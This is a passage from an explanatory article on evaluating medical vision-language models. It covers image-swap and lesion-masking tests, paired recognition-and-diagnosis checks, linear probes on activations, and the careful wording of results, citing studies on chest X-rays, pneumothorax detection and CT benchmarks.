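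The audit included two language models that received only the questions. One of them, MedGemma-27B-text, was right on 55.3% of the 2,297 questions it answered, a higher share than Mistral-Small-4-119B or LLaVA-Med-7B got with the X-rays. On the 1,976 questions whose answers depend on the X-ray, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, still slightly higher than theirs. The image helped the three multimodal models that use it, but only modestly, with balanced accuracy of 57.4% for MedGemma-1.5-4B, 61.0% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 63.4% for Gemma-4-26B.

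### Random swaps and the normal liver

The experiment in Cohere Labs' article used random swaps. Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) report it in full in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Visual Grounding in Multimodal Medical Reasoning*. They took 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks and asked each one with the real image, with a plain grey image and with a random image from the same benchmark. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the original, one trained by reinforcement learning on medical questions without images, and one trained the same way on questions with images.

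Their visual reliance score is the accuracy with real images minus the accuracy with random ones. Image sensitivity is the share of answers that change when a random image replaces the real one. The hallucinated visual reasoning rate is the share of responses that describe something in the image even though the answer stays the same with a random image.

| Version | Accuracy | Visual reliance score | Image sensitivity | Hallucinated visual reasoning |
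|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 48.2% | 38% |
| Trained without images | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 50.0% | 40% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 39.8% | 43% |

The paper concludes that 60.2% of the image-trained version's answers do not depend on the image at all. That conclusion is too strong, because a randomly chosen replacement image can have the same correct answer as the original. If both scans show a normal liver, a model that reads them perfectly will answer "Is the liver normal?" with "yes" both times. The hallucination rate has the same flaw, since the model may have described a real finding that appears in both images.

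The results on VQA-RAD, one of the four benchmarks, can also be interpreted more favourably to the image-trained version. Random images changed only 29 of its 100 answers, compared with 43 for the original model, which the paper describes as a collapse in image sensitivity. But with random images, the image-trained version lost a net 17 correct answers, while the original lost only 9. The image-trained version changed fewer answers but lost more accuracy, as it should if the real image was helping.

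On PathVQA, a benchmark of pathology images, the version trained without images scored 65% with random images and 56% with the real ones. This difference may be due to chance, since with 100 questions its 95% interval runs from 21 points worse to 5 points better with the real images.

The liver example mentioned earlier is the most interesting result for a paired check. Given an abdominal CT, both trained versions answered that the liver was normal. Zafar and colleagues then replaced the CT with a chest X-ray. Both versions recognised that the new image was a chest X-ray and couldn't settle the question. The version trained with images declined to call the liver normal, but the version trained without images still concluded that it "appears to be normal".

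A paired check would have marked this model's recognition answer as correct. The model also identified what followed from that answer, but its conclusion stayed the same. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, but it shows that a model can recognise a scan without using that information to reach its conclusion.

### Hiding the evidence

The tester can also cover only the part of the scan that shows the disease, instead of replacing the whole scan. If the tester blacks out the bright patch on the stroke patient's MRI, a grounded model should stop diagnosing a stroke, or at least diagnose it with less confidence. The diagnosis should stay the same if the tester blacks out a patch of the same size elsewhere.

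Lotfinia and colleagues did this with 452 questions about findings that radiologists had marked with a box on the X-ray. The causal grounding rate (CGR) is the share of correct answers that change when a black rectangle covers the box. Irrelevant-mask stability (IS) is the share that stay the same when the rectangle is somewhere else. The difference between the two kinds of change is the grounding specificity premium:

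GSP = CGR − (100% − IS)

They tried the irrelevant rectangle in two positions. One was a far corner of the image, and the other was usually the mirror-image position on the opposite side of the chest, which is a harder test because the rectangle also covers anatomy there.

| System | CGR | IS, corner | IS, mirrored | GSP, mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 94.4% | 84.7% | 18.2 |
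| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 97.0% | 90.4% | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 90.2% | 86.5% | 4.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 6.3% | 99.1% | 97.2% | 3.5 |

Covering the marked evidence changed more answers than covering something else, so these systems use it to some extent. But most correct answers stayed correct when the evidence was hidden. The RAD-DINO classifier did best in the swap test and worst in this one, perhaps because it relies on signs spread across the whole X-ray.

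These low rates don't necessarily mean that the models ignore the image, because a radiologist who looks at the X-ray can have a low rate too. Two radiologists read 200 X-rays, half of them with the finding, and the researchers also showed them the positive ones with parts covered. When the rectangle hid the marked evidence, one radiologist changed 38.4% of the answers that had been correct, and the other changed only 13.3%. The three multimodal models in the table changed between 20.5% and 27.7% on the same X-rays.

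The radiologists could keep their answers partly because the boxes didn't always cover all the evidence. Of 120 boxes, one radiologist rated 58 as accurate and another rated 47. Where the box was accurate, the two readers' rates rose to 62.2% and 24.4%. The researchers had also asked them to make their best judgement from the rest of the image. A low CGR is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the image, but a clearly positive GSP is fairly good evidence that it does.

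On the uncovered X-rays, the radiologists were right 86.0% and 82.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% to 73.0% for the eight systems. On a separate set of 80 X-rays, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% because it always answers yes and every X-ray had the finding. The three radiologists who read that set scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

A black rectangle also looks unnatural on an X-ray, and a model may change its answer just because the image looks strange. Rectangles placed over irrelevant parts of the scan help measure this effect. Digitally removing the lesion, as in the erasure task of *DrVD-Bench*, leaves a more natural image, but the edit can create a smudge or an oddly smooth area that the model detects instead. A tester can check for this by making the same kind of edit on a healthy part of the scan.

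A model's confidence can't replace these tests. Gemma-4-26B's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed when the evidence was covered, and 99.7% for those that didn't. The gap was wider for Qwen3-VL-32B, at 82.3% and 93.5%. This makes some sense, because an answer is easier to change when the model is less sure of it. But a hospital that kept only the most confident answers would tend to discard the ones that depend on the marked evidence.

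### Supplying the recognition answer

Swapping or hiding the image shows whether the diagnosis depends on it, but not whether the diagnosis depends on recognising the scan type. To check the second, the tester can tell the model the scan is an MRI and see whether the diagnosis improves.

In the invented case with 1,000 scans, the model diagnosed 62.2% of the 900 scans whose modality it named correctly, but only 40.0% of the 100 whose modality it got wrong. The tester would repeat the diagnosis question for every scan with the right modality stated. If accuracy on those 100 scans rises towards 62%, the model was getting some diagnoses wrong because it had not recognised the modality. If accuracy stays at 40%, something else, such as blurred images, probably caused both mistakes. Accuracy on the other 900 scans should hardly change.

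Telling the model the scan type can also improve its diagnosis without helping it interpret the image. "This is a diffusion-weighted MRI" suggests a stroke, because doctors often order that scan when they suspect one. The tester should therefore give the same hint without the image as well. If the diagnosis improves there too, the text explains at least part of the improvement.

None of the studies described here supplies the modality in this way. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTumorVQA*, supply other facts about the image. Their benchmark has questions about abdominal CTs at four levels: recognition (is there a lesion?), measurement (how large is the spleen?), visual reasoning (which kidney is larger?) and medical reasoning (how severe is the fatty liver?). They gave the model Qwen3.5-9B tools that look up outlines and measurements based on radiologists' annotations. They then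 took away the measuring tool, added random errors to the measurements, or supplied the measurements without the image:

| What the model received | Recognition | Measurement | Medical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 58.4% | 29.3% | 27.4% |
| Image and tools | 50.1% | 64.8% | 52.3% |
| Image and tools, except the measuring tool | 57.1% | 23.5% | 28.2% |
| Image and tools, with 10% random error | 45.9% | 39.6% | 45.5% |
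| Measurements without the image | 68.8% | 63.3% | 59.1% |

With the tools, medical reasoning improved from 27.4% to 52.3%, and almost all of the gain disappeared without the measuring tool. So the model had much of the medical knowledge but couldn't get the measurements from the image.

The model did even better without the image, at 59.1%. This is not very surprising, because a program worked out most of the reference answers from the same measurements. In one example, the spleen has a volume of 621 cm³, and the benchmark's rule calls anything from 500 to 800 cm³ moderately enlarged, so a model that has the volume needs only the rule to answer. The tools also caused problems, as models using them ran out of steps on 17% to 18% of the questions.

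The experiment therefore shows that measurements are enough for a model that knows the rules to answer many of these questions. But when the model answered correctly from the image alone, it could still have been guessing rather than using measurements.

It is also ambiguous when a model doesn't improve after measurements replace the image. Meissa-4B, a smaller medical model, scored 28.5% on medical reasoning from the image and 24.8% from the measurements alone, apparently because it couldn't use the correct measurements it was given. Even two radiologists who had the full CTs each got only 44.0% of the medical reasoning questions right, so failing to estimate a volume by eye isn't a basic failure of recognition.

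### When the diagnosis changes what the model reports

Conversely, a suspected diagnosis can change what the model reports in the image. In November 2026, *Trick-or-Treat* (Banerjee, Lee and colleagues) tested this on the frontier models Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

They chose 40 real chest X-rays, each compatible with a particular disease, and used an image generator to make two photographs of a patient for each. The matched photograph shows an outward sign of the same disease. The mismatched photograph shows the same person with something that looks similar but doesn't point to that disease. For example, the photographs for an X-ray that suggests chickenpox pneumonia show crusted chickenpox blisters in one and ordinary acne in the other. Each model described every photograph twice, once alone and once with the X-ray.

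| Model | Invented a sign of disease in a mismatched photo: alone / with X-ray | Missed a sign of disease in a matched photo: alone / with X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.0% / 45.0% | 27.5% / 12.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37.5% / 57.5% | 10.0% / 2.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35.0% / 45.0% | 7.5% / 2.5% |

Adding the X-ray helped when it matched the photograph but hurt when it didn't. GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, when given only the photograph. When the photograph came with an X-ray that suggested an injury, the model called the mark a bruise.

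Doctors approved every synthetic photograph, but the photographs may still contain flaws that people can't see. Such flaws can't easily explain the increase in invented signs, because the photograph is identical with and without the X-ray. The samples are small, and the increase for Gemini 4 Argon, taken by itself, could be due to chance. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded the descriptions. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test doctors on the same pairs. The prompt stated that both images came from the same patient, so a doctor who had seen the injury on the X-ray might also be more suspicious of the birthmark.

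This matters for paired checks because a model can get both answers right by suspecting a disease from one clue and then reporting the signs that usually go with it. When those signs are present, the description is correct, as with the matched photographs. Separate sessions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the image itself may contain the clue.

### Combining the paired check with a swap

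The paired check and the swap test measure different things, so both are worth running on the same scans. For each scan, the tester needs several replacements that show the same disease and several that show a different one, because a single change of answer may be luck. The diagnosis follows the image if it usually stays the same when the replacement shows the same disease and usually changes when the replacement shows a different one. If it changes about equally often in both cases, as with Mistral-Small-4-119B, the answers are unstable and the table below doesn't apply.

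| Paired check | The diagnosis follows the image | The diagnosis stays the same whatever the image |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | The model probably read the scan, though it may have used something that accompanies the disease, such as a tube. Hide the lesion to check. | The model recognised the scan, but the diagnosis probably came from the text or a habit. It is right by accident. |
| Diagnosis only | The model probably used the image but couldn't name what it was looking at. Try the recognition question in other words. | This is the strongest evidence of a diagnosis that is right by accident. |
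| Recognition only | The model uses the image but misreads this disease. | The model recognised the scan and gave a default diagnosis that happened to be wrong. |
| Neither | The model uses the image but misreads it. Supply the scan type to see whether that mistake caused the wrong diagnosis. | There is no sign that the model used the image for the diagnosis. |

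## What a pass or a failure says about understanding

If a model diagnoses a stroke but calls the MRI a CT, whether it understands the scan depends on what "understand" means. A workable meaning here is that the model connects what the image shows with what it is called and what it implies for the patient, so that its answers change correctly when the image changes. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and a tester can look for it without settling whether the model has anything like a doctor's experience of reading a scan.

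### What a failure may mean

When the model gets the diagnosis right and the scan type wrong, there are at least five possible explanations:

| Explanation | In the stroke case | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Luck or a shortcut | The model would have answered "stroke" whatever the scan showed. | Swap the scan. |
| A missing word | The model treats CTs and MRIs differently but hasn't linked the difference to their names. | Ask whether the skull is bright or dark, or give labelled examples. |
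| A misread question | The model answers which scan a stroke patient should have, not which scan this is. | Reword the question. |
| Other valid evidence | The model relied on a sign that looks the same on CT and MRI. | Hide that sign. |
| Unreported information | The model's activations distinguish MRI from CT, but its answer doesn't reflect this. | Train a classifier on the activations. |

The diagnosis would be right by accident only if the model got lucky or used a shortcut. The other explanations also involve faults, but in how the model names or reports things.

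Nourbakhsh and colleagues give an example in which a model may have misread the question. The model correctly described a brain MRI as T2-weighted, pointing out the bright fluid and darker tissue, but then answered yes when the right answer was no. A tester who graded only the final answer would have counted this as a failure to recognise the image.

Unreported information is the hardest of the five to establish, because the tester has to look inside the model.

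### The collapsed lung that two models never reported

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse and can kill within hours. Kale and Bajwa tested how well five open models detect it and six other findings on chest X-rays. They took 6,048 yes/no questions from the public collection ChestX-ray14, using 432 X-rays with and 432 without each finding.

HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered no to all 864 questions about pneumothorax. On the same X-rays, Lingshu-7B detected 67% of the cases and MedGemma-4B detected 38%. The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered no to almost every question, whatever the finding. The wrong answers sounded competent. On one positive X-ray, Qwen correctly described the clear space that a pneumothorax leaves beside the chest wall, then said the X-ray didn't show it.

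On 100 of the X-rays, both models identified a chest X-ray and a human ribcage every time. In a paired check using those two questions, every missed pneumothorax would have fallen in the "recognition only" cell. Passing easy recognition questions therefore doesn't indicate that a model can detect a given disease.

Kale and Bajwa ruled out several simple explanations. Qwen detected no pneumothorax under any of four prompts, and neither model detected any at full resolution. A version of Qwen with ten times as many parameters detected only 19 of the 432 cases. Both smaller models also missed all 432 cases from a second collection, SIIM-ACR, in which radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax. The model's design doesn't explain the failures, because Lingshu is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further medical training.

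The researchers then looked for traces of the pneumothorax inside the models. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of a model's activations and predicts whether the finding is present. They measured it by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above a random one without. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also calculated the AUC of each model's own preference for "yes" over "no":

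| Model | Cases detected | AUC of the model's own preference | AUC of the probe | Probe, no chest drain | Probe, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

(All columns except the last are for ChestX-ray14.)

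On SIIM-ACR, the probe recovered much information from two models that never reported pneumothorax. On ChestX-ray14 it recovered much less, and some of that came from chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the disease. On X-rays without a drain, the AUC for HuatuoGPT and Qwen fell below 0.5, although there were only 92 such positive cases, and they were selected by a model. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can appear to detect a concept the activations don't contain. The probe scored about 50%, as it should, until the concept was correlated with something the activations did contain, and then its accuracy rose.

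Kale and Bajwa treat SIIM-ACR as the decisive test because radiologists confirmed each pneumothorax in it. That makes the labels reliable, but an X-ray can show both a pneumothorax and a drain, so the probe may still have used the drain. But when they removed the direction in the activations that best predicted a drain, the AUC changed by at most 0.067, so the probe probably responded at least partly to the pneumothorax itself.

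On ChestX-ray14, the probe found nothing that hadn't already reached the models' output, which complicates the idea of hidden knowledge. HuatuoGPT's own preference between "yes" and "no" separated the cases slightly better than the probe did (0.641 compared with 0.613), and so did Qwen's. The models leaned towards "no" a little less strongly when there was a pneumothorax, but never enough to answer "yes".

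### Where probes help and where they fail

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested probes on a much wider range of medical questions. Their method, MedProb, leaves the model unchanged and trains a linear probe on up to 1,000 labelled questions to choose among the answer options. The probe was nearly always more accurate than the model's own answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it raised accuracy from 58.6% to 86.2% on the pathology benchmark PathVQA.

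They conclude that the main bottleneck is often how testers elicit the models' knowledge. That may be partly right, because their probes also beat a method that simply picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability, by 14.2 percentage points on average. But a probe learns from its 1,000 examples, and it can learn the habits of a benchmark as well as the content of the images. The researchers checked this by retraining the probe with blank images and with images from other questions. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on two benchmarks that consist mostly of radiology questions:

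| | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers, right image | 76.6% | 69.6% |
| Probe, right image | 84.1% | 75.3% |
| Probe, blank image | 67.7% | 68.4% |
| Probe, wrong image | 65.8% | 69.1% |

On VQA-RAD, the probe did about as well with the wrong images as the model did with the right ones. Using the right images raised the probe's score by only 6 or 7 points there, compared with 16 to 18 on SLAKE. PathVQA, where the probe's lead was largest, had no wrong-image control. When the researchers trained the models on PathVQA, their answers caught up with the probe, which suggests that its lead came largely from the labelled examples. On SLAKE and VQA-RAD, the probe stayed ahead even after the models were trained.

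The probes also transferred badly. One trained on Qwen3-VL-2B's activations scored 83.8% on PathVQA but 52.9% on VQA-RAD, which is close to guessing on a benchmark made up mostly of yes/no questions. A probe that detected general medical knowledge should have scored higher on VQA-RAD.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues read 300 responses to see where the probe helped. It helped most with simple visual questions, such as whether an organ is present or which modality an image is, when the model's reasoning led to a wrong answer. Neither the probes nor the models' answers were right about ring enhancement, a bright rim that some brain lesions show after an injection of contrast agent. In some cases, only the model was right. One model answered that an image showed lung tissue, and another recognised heart failure from thickened heart walls and widened chambers.

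A probe can fail to find information that the model has, so a negative result doesn't prove that the information is missing. This happened in the lung example, unless the model guessed. A linear probe on one layer can miss information that is spread over several layers or that a weighted sum can't extract.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Even a probe that works perfectly shows only that the information is present. As Belinkov points out in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), it doesn't show whether the model uses that information to make its predictions. One reason it might not, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses.

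In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that small language models can encode information their task doesn't require. They trained the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense couldn't help. A probe could still tell past from present tense in new sentences 78% to 83% of the time, about as well as for models trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from the ready-made word representations the models started with. But in another experiment, which used strings of letters and no ready-made representations, the models also encoded a letter inserted at random.

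Similarly, a medical model might encode that an image is an MRI because this helped with another training task, such as predicting captions, but not use that information to diagnose a stroke. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers then have to confirm in other ways, such as by changing the activations.

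One such test erases the information and checks whether the answers get worse. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, did this with simple diagrams of shapes joined by arrows. Where a probe could read a feature from the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B, they replaced those activations with an average. For node shape, this lowered accuracy by up to 55.7 points more than replacing the same number of activations at random positions, so the model was using that information.

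The test couldn't settle the more interesting case, the direction of an arrow. A probe could also recover the direction, but the model answered questions about it correctly only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Erasing the information had almost no effect, but accuracy had almost no room to fall anyway. The test would have the same limitation with a model that never reports a pneumothorax.

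For such a model, researchers can try strengthening the information instead. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on a text-only model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which had to spot urgent problems in 400 patient messages. A probe detected the urgent cases with an AUC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 45% of the 144 urgent cases, or 73% when the researchers interpreted its replies with a better method. Strengthening the 20 internal features most closely linked to urgent cases changed none of its answers. Pushing the activations hard in a different direction corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had flagged.

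The probe's AUC may also overstate how well the model recognised urgency. A physician had invented 132 of the 144 urgent messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real. A probe that could only tell invented messages from real ones would have an AUC of about 0.83.

### What a pass may mean

A model may name both the disease and the scan type correctly through two unrelated shortcuts, such as inferring the disease from the patient's history and reading the scan type from a label in the corner.

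The model may also have inferred one answer from the other. If nearly all the stroke images in its training data were MRIs, it could call any image of a stroke an MRI. It would then get the modality right because it had detected the stroke, whereas a clinician identifies the modality before making a diagnosis. To catch this, the tester can include strokes on CT and bleeds on MRI, so that the disease no longer predicts the modality.

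A model may also pass because it was trained on the recognition questions. The standard prompt for MediX-R1, a family of medical models, requires the model to label the modality before reasoning about the question, and its developers used a similar template in training. Labelling the modality first may be good practice, but training a model to do so makes a correct modality answer weaker evidence about how it reaches its diagnoses. Training for consistency weakens such evidence more generally, as the work on macular oedema showed. A tester can guard against this by writing new recognition questions that are unlikely to resemble the training data.

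### Competence and performance

In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction linguists make between competence, what a speaker knows about a language, and performance, what the speaker produces on a particular occasion. Tired people make grammatical mistakes that they would recognise at once, so a slip doesn't prove that they don't know the rule.

A paired check measures a model's performance, which can fall far short of its competence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-30B answered only 6.0% of a set of four-option medical questions correctly, while a probe scored 88.0%. They take this as evidence that generating text suppresses the model's clinical knowledge. But random guessing would score 25%, so the most likely cause is a problem with the format of the answers or with how the researchers extracted them.

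The distinction can also become an excuse, because people can always blame a failure on the test conditions. Anyone who makes that defence should name the obstacle and show that the model passes without it. The defence meets this standard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on contrast in CT slices, since the model did well once it had a few worked examples. Neither different prompts nor sharper images helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pneumothorax, so the defence lacks that support there. For a patient with a collapsed lung, a model that encodes the finding but never reports it is no more useful than one that doesn't encode it.

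Doctors would almost certainly pass the same test on modality, but they might get harder recognition questions wrong. The experts who took *MedBLINK* averaged 96.4%. If a doctor answered each of five recognition questions with that accuracy, and the mistakes were independent, the doctor would get at least one wrong on 17% of images (1 − 0.964⁵). An experienced radiologist might also recognise a disease at a glance and then describe its features incompletely. None of the studies described here gave doctors both recognition and diagnosis questions about the same images and counted the mismatches, so there is no human rate to compare with.

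People would reasonably treat a doctor's mistake differently. A radiologist who writes "CT" under an MRI has passed years of exams and read thousands of scans under supervision, so a slip is by far the most likely explanation. A model with a high benchmark score has no comparable record, especially if it could have achieved much of that score without the images, so the same mistake should lower confidence in the model more.

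### The case for consistency tests

Consistency tests do not require access to a model's activations, so a tester can run them on a proprietary model through its ordinary interface. The probes described above require an open model.

Repeated failures can refute a claim of competence, however accurate the diagnoses are. The claim that a model reads brain scans as a radiologist does implies that it can tell an MRI from a CT. If it repeatedly fails to, across several wordings of the question and with the options in every order, the claim is false.

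Several recognition questions together can provide much stronger evidence than one. Suppose a model that read the scan properly would answer each of five questions correctly 95% of the time, and a model that reached the diagnosis by accident would do so 70% of the time. Each right answer then multiplies the odds of a proper reading by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or 1.36, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.17. Starting from even odds, the results are:

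| Recognition answers | Probability of a proper reading |
|---|---|
| One right | 58% |
| Five right | 82% |
| Four right, one wrong | 36% |

One mistake outweighs four right answers in this example, because models that read the scan properly rarely make mistakes, while models that diagnose it correctly by accident still often get the recognition questions right. An easy modality question provides little evidence, because if both kinds of model name the modality correctly 99% of the time, a right answer leaves the odds unchanged.

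### The case against them

The calculation assumes that the five answers are independent, but they often aren't. A model that suspects a stroke can infer what the scan should look like and answer all five questions from that inference. Five right answers would then provide little more evidence than one. Models can even give consistent answers without the image. Many lucky diagnoses also come with a correct recognition answer, so a tester who relied on consistency alone would miss them.

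A deeper objection is that the tests assume a model reaches a diagnosis the way a doctor does. The RAD-DINO classifier, for example, gets diagnostic information from chest X-rays without any language. If a model can reach a sound diagnosis without the concepts doctors use, failing a test of those concepts is weak evidence against its diagnosis.

This objection is right about the diagnosis but not about understanding, which here includes connecting the image with the name of the scan type. That connection also matters in practice, because a doctor who checks a model's report needs its description of the scan to be right. A model that writes "CT" on an MRI report has made a mistake even if it found the stroke properly.

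The objections weaken the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. Repeated failure on a real prerequisite is good evidence that the model lacks part of a radiologist's understanding, although it may still have reached the diagnosis from the right evidence. A pass is good evidence of understanding only if the recognition questions were hard, the model couldn't have answered them from the text or from one another, and the diagnosis changed when the evidence in the image changed.

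### How to word the results

A report should describe what the model did and name the explanations that the tests ruled out. For the invented case with 1,000 scans, and for the further tests, it might use wording like this:

| Result | Fair wording | Too strong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right, modality wrong | "Of 600 correct diagnoses, 40 came with a wrong answer about the modality." | "The model guessed 40 of its diagnoses." |
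| Both right | "The model answered both questions correctly for 560 scans." | "The model understood 560 scans." |
| The diagnosis changes with the disease but not with the patient | "The diagnosis depends on something in the image that goes with the disease." | "The model reasons like a radiologist." |
| A probe recovers the finding | "A classifier trained on the model's activations could partly detect the finding." | "The model knows the answer but hides it." |

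Kale and Bajwa make a claim of the last kind in their abstract, that pneumothorax is "represented internally but suppressed at the output". Suppression would mean that the model had the finding available for its answer and something blocked it. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they say the probe shows that the finding can be decoded but not that the model uses it. The signal was also weaker in HuatuoGPT and Qwen than in the models that detected the disease, and it faded towards the last layers.

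Two models reported none of 432 confirmed pneumothoraces in SIIM-ACR. A linear probe trained on their activations ranked an X-ray with a pneumothorax above one without it 72% to 75% of the time. We don't know whether the models use this information, or how much of it comes from chest drains.
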